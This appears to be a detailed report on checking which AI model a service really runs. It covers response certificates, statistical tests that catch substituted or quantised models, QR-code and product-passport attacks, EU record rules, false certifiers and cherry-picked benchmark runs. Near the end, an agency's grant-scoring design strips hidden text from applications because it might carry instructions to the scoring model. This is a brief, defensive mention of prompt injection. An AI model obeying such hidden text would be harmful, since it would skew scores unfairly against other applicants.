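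A harmless security patch changes the report just as a new model does. If the customer accepts only the configuration from March, they lose the service when Tarn installs the patch, but if they accept every new report, they are trusting the name again. Somebody has to decide which changes leave the old evaluation valid and repeat the evaluation after the others.

### Certificates for single responses

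A customer who buys through a reseller may trust the model's developer and doubt only the reseller. In that case the developer could sign each answer. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a way to add this to existing services:

1. The customer's software includes a fresh random number in the request and asks for a certificate.
2. The developer's server computes a digest of the request as the customer wrote it, including the random number.
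3. It computes a digest of the answer. If the answer arrives piece by piece, each piece goes into a running chain of digests, so a missing, added or reordered piece would break the chain.
4. It signs the two digests together and attaches the signature to the answer.

A reseller that sent a GPT-5 request to GLM-4-9B couldn't produce OpenAI's signature, and if it added hidden text to the prompt, the request's digest wouldn't match. The customer can also require an error message instead of an unsigned answer, so the reseller can't drop the certificate unnoticed. If the customer wants a trusted intermediary to edit requests, the intermediary can sign a receipt for each edit.

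The certificate doesn't prove which weights ran or whether the developer added its own prompt. If Tarn itself replaces Plover with a cheaper model, Tarn will sign that model's answer. Guan has tested a prototype only on a simulated service, and the design has no benefit until a developer adopts it.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also proposes attaching a certificate to each response. This one contains a digest of the machine-learning component, and a proof-checking program can verify the certificate in under a second. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, which is convenient, but it also means the digest only identifies a model and doesn't establish that this model wrote the answer.

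### Comparing answers with a reference model

Outside checks need nothing from the provider except its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to a prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes

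D = average k within the trusted answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two groups.

If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. If two answers from the same group agree at 12 positions on average and two from different groups agree at only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often D is at least 6.

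A test by Gao and colleagues compares a served model's answers with those of the published model. With about 250 answers of up to 50 tokens from each, it caught a median of 77.4 percent of altered models, including quantised and watermarked ones, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. A provider might fail because it quantised the model to save money or because it implemented a setting incorrectly.

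A host that cheats only some of the time is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that when a quantised copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the same test did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses this case by running the claimed model and scoring each answer separately by how improbable it is under that model. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for this shift before counting the answers that still look unusually improbable.

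TokenRhythm tested its method with 200 requests, 10 percent of which were answered by a cheaper model. The method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9 percent of the time. It failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. TokenRhythm also adapted two older tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), and neither detected any of the 10 percent substitutions. The company was comparing its own method with competing ones, but Cai and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in Gao and colleagues' test.

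### Replaying the answer with the same random numbers

A tester with the weights usually cannot repeat a request and get exactly the same text, because of the rounding differences that also make training hard to repeat. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services, with the models set to always choose the most likely token, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies.

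Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), allows for these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the tester knows the seed that generated the random numbers, they can replay the choice:

1. The tester feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model.
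2. At each position, they add the same random numbers to the scores and find the token with the highest total.
3. If the provider chose a different token, they record the gap between the two totals.
4. They average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from machines known to be honest.

Suppose the totals for "river" and "stream" are 14.31 and 14.30. Rounding could easily reverse them, and an answer with "stream" adds only 0.01 to the sum of the gaps. A gap of 3 would be much harder to explain by rounding. When the provider is honest, its token matches the tester's more than 98 percent of the time.

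The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. A score of 1 means the method separates honest and altered services perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The scores cover only false-alarm rates below 1 percent.

| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
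| The model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature (randomness setting) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Detecting a heavily quantised model takes only three hundred tokens, about a page of text. The standard scoring did not detect the small change in temperature, although the change showed up when the tester's hardware and software matched the provider's.

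A second version of the method needs even less text. The provider sends compressed samples of the model's internal values along with the answer, and the tester compares these with their own samples. For 4-bit weights, the score was 0.985 after two tokens and 1.000 after four. This version requires the provider to change its software, and it can't check whether the provider picked the tokens properly.

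Both versions require the weights, so customers can use them only for open models. The seed matters less, because a customer can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved much as their advertised number formats would suggest. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A host could also serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for ordinary requests.

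### Checking a closed model

For a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, a tester can only check a reseller by comparing it with the official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask simple questions such as "pick a number from this list", because models differ in which answers they give most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, in tests where the substitute answered every request.

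*KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 honest services, at a cost of about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra. With only 16 honest services, though, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17 percent would have a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms.

Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings could raise a flag even when the model was the same. This is a false alarm for somebody trying to prove that a reseller swapped the model, but it may be useful to somebody relying on an evaluation, since a new system prompt can change a model's behavior as much as new weights can.

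The official service used as a reference may itself have changed since the evaluation. A tester can save the service's answers on the day of the evaluation and compare later answers with them, but a provider could tune an updated model to give the old answers to the questions it expects. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some questions so that others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. They recommend such checks for researchers who want to know whether a model has drifted, and attested serving for regulators, who may face a provider that wants to hide a change.

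## QR codes and product passports

All the checks described so far begin after the customer has found the right record. Tarn's signed card for Plover may be accurate, current and correctly matched to its files, but that doesn't help a reader who has landed on somebody else's page. Readers often reach a record through a *data carrier*, a printed or displayed code that leads to it. The most common is the QR code, a square pattern that stores a short text, usually a web address. A careful reader might spot a changed letter in a printed web address, but nobody can read a QR code by eye, so a false one looks as genuine as a real one.

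QR codes matter most when AI comes inside a physical product, because the buyer may have no other way to find the model's record. For example, a company called Tarn might sell a pocket translator that runs a model called Plover, with a QR code on the back that links to Plover's model card.

### Stickers, copies and hijacked pages

The simplest attack is to cover the code with a sticker whose own code opens a page the attacker controls, which can show a forged card or a password prompt. In early 2022, officials in Austin, Texas, found that QR stickers on 29 of the city's parking pay stations sent drivers to a fake payment site. Austin didn't use QR codes on its pay stations, so drivers had no genuine code to compare the stickers with.

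A counterfeiter can also copy a genuine code, for example by printing Tarn's code on the back of a translator that runs a much weaker model. A suspicious buyer who scans it reaches Tarn's real website and finds Plover's real card with a valid signature, which makes the fake more convincing than it would be without a code.

A genuine QR code on a genuine product can still lead to a page that somebody else controls. In 2015 a man in Germany scanned the code on a bottle of Heinz ketchup and got a pornographic website. Heinz had printed the code for a competition and later let the web address lapse, and somebody else had registered it. Products are often still in use after the web addresses printed on them have lapsed, and the maker can't change the code on a product it has already sold.

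Tarn can sign the card itself, as before. It can also put a signature inside the QR code, next to the address or the translator's serial number, so that a scanner with Tarn's public key can check the code before opening anything. This is what each signature achieves:

| Attack | Signature inside the code | Signature on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker over the code | Stops it if the scanner refuses unsigned codes | Exposes a forged record if the reader's software insists on Tarn's signature, but not a genuine record for a different product |
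| Genuine code copied onto a fake product | Doesn't stop it, because the copy includes the signature | Doesn't stop it, because the record is genuine |
| Hijacked page | Doesn't stop it, because the address in the code hasn't changed | Exposes an altered record on the same condition, but not an old one |

An ordinary phone camera checks neither signature. It opens unsigned codes the same way it opens signed ones, so an attacker can leave the signature out.

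The EU's COVID certificates, which countries began issuing in 2021, are the best-known case of signed codes working on a large scale. Each QR code held a person's vaccination or test details and a signature from a national issuer. Checkers used an app that rejected any code without a valid signature. They were also supposed to compare the name on the screen with an identity document, because the app would accept a screenshot of someone else's certificate. In October 2021, valid certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online. European officials found no sign that the signing keys had leaked and thought somebody had misused a login to an issuing system.

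For a model that customers download, comparing the files with the digests in the card serves the same purpose as the identity document. A person holding a translator usually can't access the files inside it. Tarn could instead give each translator its own serial number and code. If people scanned the same number in Lisbon and Oslo on the same afternoon, at least one of the two would be a copy, but the scans alone wouldn't show which.

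### How well people spot a false address

Most scanners display the address before opening it, which leaves the final check to the user. In *Development, Evaluation, and Implementation of SEQR*, Mossano, Veit and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable that check is and whether a better scanner improves it.

The researchers recruited 556 adults in the United States online and split them into four equal groups. Each person worked through 12 simulated scans, six with genuine addresses of well-known organisations, such as PayPal and the BBC, and six with false ones, and chose whether to open each page or cancel. One group used an imitation of Apple's scanner and another an imitation of Samsung's. The other two used SEQR, the researchers' own design, which shows only the part of the address that identifies its owner, in widely spaced letters. SEQR outlines its message in green if the site is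 among the 100 most visited. Otherwise, it uses a grey outline and disables the "open" button for three seconds. One of the SEQR groups read a short tutorial first.

| Scanner | All correct answers | False addresses refused | Genuine addresses opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQR, with tutorial | 93.35% | 94.24% | 92.45% |
| SEQR, no tutorial | 82.73% | 83.93% | 81.53% |
| Apple | 75.24% | 68.94% | 81.53% |
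| Samsung | 65.11% | 55.52% | 74.70% |

Someone who opened every page would have scored 50 percent overall. With Samsung's scanner, people judged about eight of the 12 scans correctly, but on the false addresses alone they did little better than chance.

The Samsung design shows the whole address, which seems to have made false addresses harder to spot. One false address was CNN's real one with another ending added. The end of a site's name determines who owns it, so the page did not belong to CNN. Only 19 percent of the Samsung group refused it, compared with 94 percent of those given SEQR and the tutorial. Mossano and colleagues also examined ten popular scanning apps. Nine showed the full address, as Samsung's scanner does, and none assessed the risk of a site.

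These results probably overstate how well every group would do in practice. The researchers told participants the study's purpose beforehand, and half the addresses were false, so people were looking for tricks. The scans were screenshots in a survey, so participants had no parking meter to pay and no queue behind them. The tutorial came just before the test and taught the same kinds of trick that the test used. It also accounts for more than half of SEQR's lead over Apple, since the SEQR group without it was only 7.5 points ahead. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that such training wears off after five or six months.

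A second study, with 417 new participants, gave similar results for a revised version of SEQR. It scored 94.18 percent with its tutorial, against 76.26 percent for the open-source scanner it was based on. Both studies used the same 12 addresses, so the second doesn't show how well people would do with others.

A buyer who has never heard of Tarn Labs can't tell whether its address should end in "labs" or "ai", whereas most people know how to spell PayPal. SEQR would outline Tarn's genuine address in grey. Even with well-known names, people who hadn't had the tutorial refused 34 percent of the genuine addresses outlined in grey. The tutorial cut this to 14 percent.

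False codes are also much rarer in daily life than they were in the test. If one code in a thousand were false and people behaved like the tutorial group, they would refuse about 80 genuine codes for every false one they caught. Some would presumably start ignoring the grey outline.

Mossano and colleagues review field experiments on how people respond to QR codes when nobody has warned them. In Chicago, researchers put up posters with QR codes and interviewed 42 people who scanned them. Two-thirds had opened the page without looking at the address and had judged the code by the poster's layout. In another experiment, with posters that imitated those of the US Centers for Disease Control, 67 percent of participants gave up their Google or Facebook login at an optional sign-in step. In an experiment with emailed requests for donations, 54 percent of people went ahead when they had to type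 in the bank details, compared with 87 percent when a QR code filled them in.

The review also describes how a producer can unknowingly print a false code. Some online tools for making QR codes secretly encode an address other than the one the user typed. If Tarn used one, it would print the attacker's address on its own products, and there would be no sticker to notice.

### What the crime figures show

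Official statistics give little indication of how often this happens. The FBI now receives almost 3,000 complaints of internet crime a day (FBI, 2026). Phishing and spoofing were the largest category in 2025, with 191,561 complaints, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That figure covers all routes, including email and text message, so it doesn't show how many cases began with a QR code. The report's total of $20.877 billion in losses covers all internet crime.

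In a narrower British count, Action Fraud, then the national fraud reporting service, recorded 784 reports of QR phishing between April 2024 and April 2025, with losses of almost £3.5 million, or roughly £4,400 a report. The true number is certainly higher, because many victims never report a fraud and some never learn that a QR code was the cause. None of these figures separate codes that led to a false product record from the far more common fake payment and login pages, so there is no good estimate of how often attackers have used QR codes to pass off false product records.

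### The EU's digital product passport

The EU will soon require a very large number of goods to come with codes that link to *digital product passports*. A passport records a product's characteristics, such as its materials and how to repair or recycle it. People open it by scanning a data carrier on the product, its packaging or its papers. The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation of 2024 sets up the system, and separate laws extend it to batteries, toys, construction products and detergents. The system doesn't cover AI models, but it is a useful comparison because its designers had to decide who may register a record, how anyone would notice a change and what registration confirms.

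Batteries will be the first products to need a passport in the EU. From 18 February 2027, the requirement will apply to every electric car or e-bike battery sold there, and to every industrial battery above two kilowatt-hours. *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the official guidance lists 71 items of information, some of them optional. Rules for textiles, tyres and furniture should follow over the next few years.

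Sattanino and Ongaro (2026) explain in *Digital Product Passport Latest Updates* that a central registry stores the identifiers and some registration details, while the producer or a service provider it hires keeps the full passport. Both work for Renoon, which sells passport software.

1. Ostler proves its identity to the registry, which the European Commission runs.
2. It writes a passport for the battery and stores it on its own server or with a provider, along with a back-up copy at a provider.
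3. It registers the passport. The registry's software reads the passport, checks its format, stores the battery's identifier with the date and time, and returns a registration number.
4. Ostler prints a QR code on the battery.
5. A buyer scans the code, and the phone opens the passport on the server that holds it.

The buyer's phone doesn't check the registry when it scans a code, so if somebody puts a sticker with a false code over Ostler's, the phone opens the false page even though Ostler's registry entry is correct. The Ecodesign Regulation also provides for a public web portal where people can search for passports without using the printed code, but a buyer would need a reason to go there.

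### What registration proves

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026), of 16 July. According to the EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026), the Commission launched the registry and a testing environment on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 6 August, two and a half weeks after the launch.

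A company must prove its identity before it can register passports. The usual proof is a *qualified electronic seal*, a company's equivalent of a personal signature, made with a certificate from a provider that EU governments supervise. A company can also use an official electronic statement of its details, and a sole trader can use a personal electronic signature. This requires much stronger proof of identity than opening a Hugging Face account. An impostor couldn't register as Ostler by picking a similar username, though a real company with a confusingly similar name could register under its own.

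A company's verified status lasts until its certificate or other proof expires, up to a maximum of three years. After that, the company can't register new passports or change existing entries until it proves its identity again. This limits how long a defunct company's access remains usable. A company that forgets to renew can't correct its mistakes, but it can still transfer its passports to another verified company.

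At registration, the software confirms that the passport contains the required data in the required format and covers the right thing, whether a single item, a batch or a whole model. Where relevant, it also checks the product's customs code and the link to the back-up copy. It doesn't check whether the contents are true. If Ostler writes that 20 percent of the cobalt is recycled when the real share is 5 percent, the passport still passes. According to Recital 16 of the Regulation (an introductory paragraph that explains the rules), the automatic checks "should not be deemed to constitute proof of compliance". National inspectors remain responsible for establishing whether the data is correct.

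Ostler can then download a *proof of registration*, which contains the product's identifier, the company's name, the time the latest version of the passport was registered and a digest of that version. A qualified electronic seal protects the proof. If someone later broke into Ostler's server and changed the passport, or Ostler quietly rewrote it, anyone holding the proof could compute the new digest and see that it no longer matched the one in the proof.

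Few buyers are likely to make that comparison. Only the company that registered the passport can download the proof, so a buyer has to get it from the seller. Each copy stays available in the registry for 90 days, after which the company must generate another. The Regulation doesn't specify a hash function or whether the digest covers the parts of the passport that only inspectors or repairers may read. If the digest covers those parts, members of the public couldn't recompute it because they can see only the open part.

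The registry also time-stamps each update, and the Commission keeps a log of every change for as long as the registration exists. It keeps login logs for six months and logs of administrative actions for five years. The Regulation requires the Commission to make the logs impossible to alter, but outsiders can't confirm that it has. National authorities can ask for the relevant logs when they suspect an incident, but the public has nothing like Sigstore's transparency logs, so the whole scheme relies on trust in the Commission.

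These safeguards protect better against a hijacked page than against a copied code. If a counterfeiter puts Ostler's genuine code on a fake battery, no record changes, so every digest and log entry remains correct. But battery passports apply to individual batteries, so finding the same identifier on many batteries would suggest that the code had been copied. Passports for a whole model give no such clue, because every genuine unit has the same identifier.

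### Whether the security standards are final

Eight technical standards set out the details of digital product passports, and two of them cover security (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). EN 18239 covers who may read or change which data, and EN 18246 covers whether the data is authentic and unaltered. *Digital Product Passport Standards* (Sattanino and Ongaro, 2026) reports that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC published these two on 16 September and the other six on 27 May.

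The two security standards don't yet have the same legal weight as the six earlier ones. The European Commission officially recognised those six on 14 July in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026), so the law presumes that a passport built to them meets the matching legal requirements. At the end of September it had still not recognised the two on security. In October, Abrosimov (2026) argued in a Norwegian opinion piece, *Snart må industrien vise frem et eget pass*, that companies could no longer use unfinished rules as an excuse and that very few were ready.

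The final draft of CEN's access standard, *FprEN 18239* (2026), leaves the most important choices, about who gets access to what, to the separate laws for each group of products.

The authenticity standard bears more directly on false codes. Its public draft from August 2025, CEN's *Digital product passport*, may differ from the final text. The draft defines a signed block of data that can travel with a product or its passport. It requires that checking a passport be free of charge and that there be a way to flag compromised passports. It puts the security features of data carriers outside its scope. A producer "should" protect the physical code against substitution, but only "when justified by a value/cost relationship or mandated by law". The draft doesn't require users to verify anything.

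The draft also calls for at least one code on each product that opens the passport without extra software. This is sensible, since few shoppers would install an app to look up a battery. But ordinary phones don't check signatures inside codes, so a producer who wanted a signed code might have to print it beside the plain one. A thief would stick a fake code over the plain one, which nearly everybody scans.

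### The AI Act's declaration, marking and database

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a comparable set of records for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Plover wouldn't need them on its own, because the requirement applies to a finished system with a particular purpose, not to the model inside it. But suppose a company called Harrow builds Sift, a tool that uses Plover to rank job applications.

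Under Article 47, Harrow must write an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for Sift's compliance with the Act's requirements, and keep it for ten years. The Act doesn't make clear whether the declaration must be machine-readable, though people often describe it that way. It calls for a "written machine readable, physical or electronically signed" declaration, which could mean a machine-readable document with either kind of signature, or could allow a paper document. Either way, Harrow doesn't have to use an electronic signature, so an employer may receive a scanned page that software can't authenticate.

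Article 48 covers the CE marking, the two-letter logo a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU rules. A system that customers use online carries a digital version. Harrow may use it only if people can easily reach the marking through Sift's interface, through "an easily accessible machine-readable code" such as a QR code, or by other electronic means. The Article doesn't require the code to have a signature or to lead to the declaration. Anyone can copy the logo and print a code that leads to a page displaying it.

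Article 49 requires Harrow to register itself and Sift in an EU database before selling the system, which Article 71 requires the Commission to build. The entry includes Sift's trade name, its purpose, whether it is still on sale and a copy of the declaration. The public can search most of the database, and the information should be machine-readable. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

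None of this is due yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems like Sift now have until 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The requirement to register in the database doesn't cover AI inside such products.

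The table compares what the two sets of rules require. The Commission may add some of the missing safeguards when it builds the AI database, since the Act leaves most of the technical design to it.

| Safeguard | Product passport | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the registrant's identity | Qualified seal or an accepted alternative, renewed at least every three years | No method specified |
| Code that leads to the record | On the product, its packaging or its papers | Optional, as one way to reach the CE marking |
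| Public access | Yes, to the open part of each passport | Yes, apart from the sensitive uses |
| Second copy of the record | Back-up at a service provider | Copy of the declaration in the database |
| Automatic check of the format | Yes | Not required |
| Digest of the record | In the sealed proof of registration | Not required |
| Time-stamped versions and protected logs | Yes | Not required |
| Digest of the product itself | No | Not required |

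An employer thinking of buying Sift can compare the declaration a salesperson sent with the copy in the database. If the employer goes to the database directly, without scanning any code, a sticker or a fake Harrow website can't mislead them. But the comparison is reliable only if the database entry came from Harrow, which is why the passport's identity rules would help here. A thief with Harrow's password could replace the declaration, and without public digests or version histories the employer couldn't see the earlier version.

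A battery has no digest, so the passport rules have to rely on printed identifiers to connect the record to the object. Sift is software, so a digest could identify its exact files, including Plover's weights. The Act requires the system's name and any further "unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable. Harrow could use a digest as that reference, but a version number would probably also satisfy the rule. If Harrow used only a version number and kept it after replacing Plover with a cheaper model, the declaration, the marking and the database entry would look the same.

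## Records that are false, outdated or withdrawn

Suppose an employer finds Harrow's declaration in the EU database, the entry came from Harrow, and a digest ties it to the exact files in Sift. The declaration could still be false, leave out tests that went badly, or be out of date. A signature check can't detect any of these problems, because Harrow did sign this declaration about these files.

### Holding a signer to its word

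The usual answer to a lying signer is the claimant model, which the Coalition for Secure AI recommends for AI models. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source transparency log software, sets out the roles. A *claimant* signs a statement, and a *believer* takes an action that they wouldn't take if the claim were false. Somebody else tests whether the claim is true and reports false ones to an *arbiter*, who can warn the believers. For Plover's score, the argument goes like this:

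1. Only Tarn's key could have signed the card, so Tarn can't later deny having claimed 81.2.
2. Somebody repeats the test and gets 74.6.
3. Anyone can compare the signed card with the new result and see that Tarn's claim was false.
4. Customers stop trusting everything Tarn signs, including the cards of its other models.
5. Tarn expects this, so it tells the truth in the first place.

Trillian requires that a reader can work out the claim from the statement alone, and that the claim is falsifiable. "Plover is safe" isn't falsifiable, and a reader can't work out the claim from a bare "81.2" without the benchmark, its version and the settings.

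Each part of a claim needs someone who can test it. *The Claimant Model*, a tutorial from Google TrustFabric, uses the example of a phone maker that logs its software updates. The phone maker can check that it made each update, but a security company has to look for malware. Anyone with the weights and the benchmark can test the score on Plover's card, but perhaps only Tarn's staff know whether the card's list of training data is complete. The claimant argument is therefore much stronger for scores than for bills of materials.

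The last step also depends on what Tarn has to lose. If a lie would bring in G, the chance of being caught is p and getting caught would cost L, then lying pays whenever G is greater than p × L. Suppose the false score is worth $50,000 in sales. A company whose reputation is worth $2 million should be honest if the chance of being caught is above 2.5 percent, but one whose reputation is worth $20,000 gains from the lie even if it is certain to be caught. Whoever uploaded the fake Qwen2 models had even less at stake, and kept uploading after the first deletions.

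A signer can also dispute the first step by claiming that somebody stole its key. That excuse is hard to believe if the signer advertised the score for months, but it might work for a claim that few people noticed.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Certification authorities have worked under an arrangement like this for years, but detection can be slow, as a recent case shows. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's website lookup service, without Cloudflare's authorisation. Fina said it had made them for internal tests and entered the wrong address, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

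Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, so anyone could have found them. Cloudflare operates such logs and alerts its customers to false certificates, but it missed these ones for more than 18 months. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains, because the alerts were too numerous for its staff to review. A member of the public posted about the certificates on a discussion site on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before it began investigating on 3 September.

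Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare complained. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve and revoked the other three the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. It called the discovery lucky, because most software that uses this kind of service doesn't require certificates to be in a log, and Fina could have left them out of it.

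Microsoft could act as arbiter because its software determines which authorities millions of computers trust. Browser makers have the same power. Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting certificates that Entrust, another authority, issued after November 2024, because of concerns about its compliance with security standards. However, Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to keep supplying its customers through a partner, SSL.com.

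Nobody has comparable power over claims about AI models. Sigsum, a project for logging signed checksums, noted the same gap when it applied the claimant model to reproducible software builds, where no official body acts as arbiter. A hub can delete a model with a false score, but the developer can still advertise the score elsewhere.

In Trillian, the believer decides how much checking an action needs. "Trust but verify" means acting now and relying on somebody to catch a lie later, which is reasonable when the decision is low-stakes and the signer has a good reputation. For a high-stakes or irreversible decision, the believer should wait until somebody has tested the claim. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model, for example, shouldn't be the one to discover the false score by using the model.

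### The certifier that the applicant invented

A customer who doubts a company's own claims may ask for an outside certificate, but the certifier can lie too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018 to use a data centre in Maryland. The contract required a high standard of reliability and security, and the contractor supplied letters from a body called Uptime Council certifying the data centre at Tier IV, the highest level.

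Investigators concluded that the company's chief executive had created Uptime Council and drafted the letters himself, according to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary by the agency's internal watchdog. Five years later, he had an employee send an updated letter with more false statements. The government alleged that Uptime Council wasn't an operating company and had never inspected the building, according to NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims*.

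A grand jury indicted the chief executive in 2024. In January 2026 he entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which is not a conviction but requires him to pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty. He also agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a civil case.

Digital signatures would not have exposed these letters. Uptime Council could have obtained a key, signed each letter and entered it in a public log, and the SEC's software would have confirmed that Uptime Council had signed it. The company's name resembled that of the Uptime Institute, the established body that awards Tier ratings. The SEC needed to ask who ran the certifier and whether it had ever certified anyone else. Twelve years passed between the start of the contract and an indictment, so a short-lived company could have closed long before then.

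More recent accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells AI-assisted compliance certification. In 2026 an anonymous author alleged that Delve had produced identical audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls, and Inc. reported that several clients had announced moves to its rivals. Delve attributed the similar reports to standard industry templates. Its founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The allegations remain unproven, but the clients' reaction shows that customers may leave a certifier before anybody has established the facts, so an honest signer can also lose business under the claimant model.

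### Legal penalties

The signer of a false record may face a fine as well as damage to its reputation. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide annual turnover for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The limit is the higher amount for large companies and the lower one for small companies. The rule covers only replies to requests, so it doesn't apply to a false benchmark score that Tarn shows only to customers, though fraud law might.

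Harrow faces a higher maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent if Sift breaks the Act's main requirements, regardless of what is in its declaration. Article 101 sets the same maximum for makers of general-purpose models who give misleading information in response to a European Commission request.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law doesn't punish statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

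The civil penalty applies only to the larger developers and is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An ordinary claim about accuracy, like Plover's 81.2, isn't covered.

General fraud law can reach further when the customer is a government. Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle claims that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in military contracts, according to the US Department of Justice. The government's complaint alleged that the university reported a security score of 98 for a "virtual" environment that didn't correspond to the systems doing the work the government was paying for. The settlement resolved the allegations without a court finding.

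### One run published out of ten

Tarn can mislead customers without signing anything false. Suppose Plover averages 79 on the benchmark, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If Tarn runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score, that score will be about 81.2 on average. A chip's report or a mathematical proof would confirm that score, because the run happened.

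Choosing which test results to report can also make a record misleading. If Plover has a one in ten chance of doing impressively well on each of 20 unrelated benchmarks, it has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of doing so on at least one.

Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick may have benefited from private testing as well as from the special version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of LMArena, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before the release. LMArena allowed such tests, but readers of the public table couldn't see how many there had been.

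The remedy is for Tarn to sign a test plan and enter it in a transparency log before running the test. The plan would identify the weights by digest and state the benchmark, the settings and the number of runs. If it promised ten runs and Tarn published one, customers would know that nine were missing. Similarly, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005. Publishing a plan works only if somebody compares it with the results. Oxford researchers did this for 67 trials in five top journals and found that only nine had reported everything as planned.

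One recent proposal combines such a plan with secure hardware. In Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the setting is a public agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but applicants want to know that it applied the same rules to everyone. The design works as follows:

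1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of digests for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software, and enters the list in a transparency log.
2. When an application arrives, the agency records the digest of the original file. It removes hidden text, which might contain instructions to the model, and records the digest of the cleaned version.
3. A TEE loads the model and the rules and signs a report of what it loaded. An independent party compares the report with the logged list.
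4. The model scores the application. The TEE signs the scores, the digests and a timestamp from an outside service as one bundle, which then goes into another log.

An appeals board could use this to confirm that the agency hadn't changed its rules after seeing who applied. The digests wouldn't show whether the rules were good, and Bicakci acknowledges that flawed rules would pass if the agency applied them consistently. He also acknowledges that an agency keeping its own list has a conflict of interest, and suggests giving the list to a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations.

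The design doesn't completely stop selective reporting. The bundle enters the log only after leaving the TEE, so an agency could score one application three times and log only the result it preferred. Repeated runs aren't among the six threats that Bicakci analyses. The design also has not been built.

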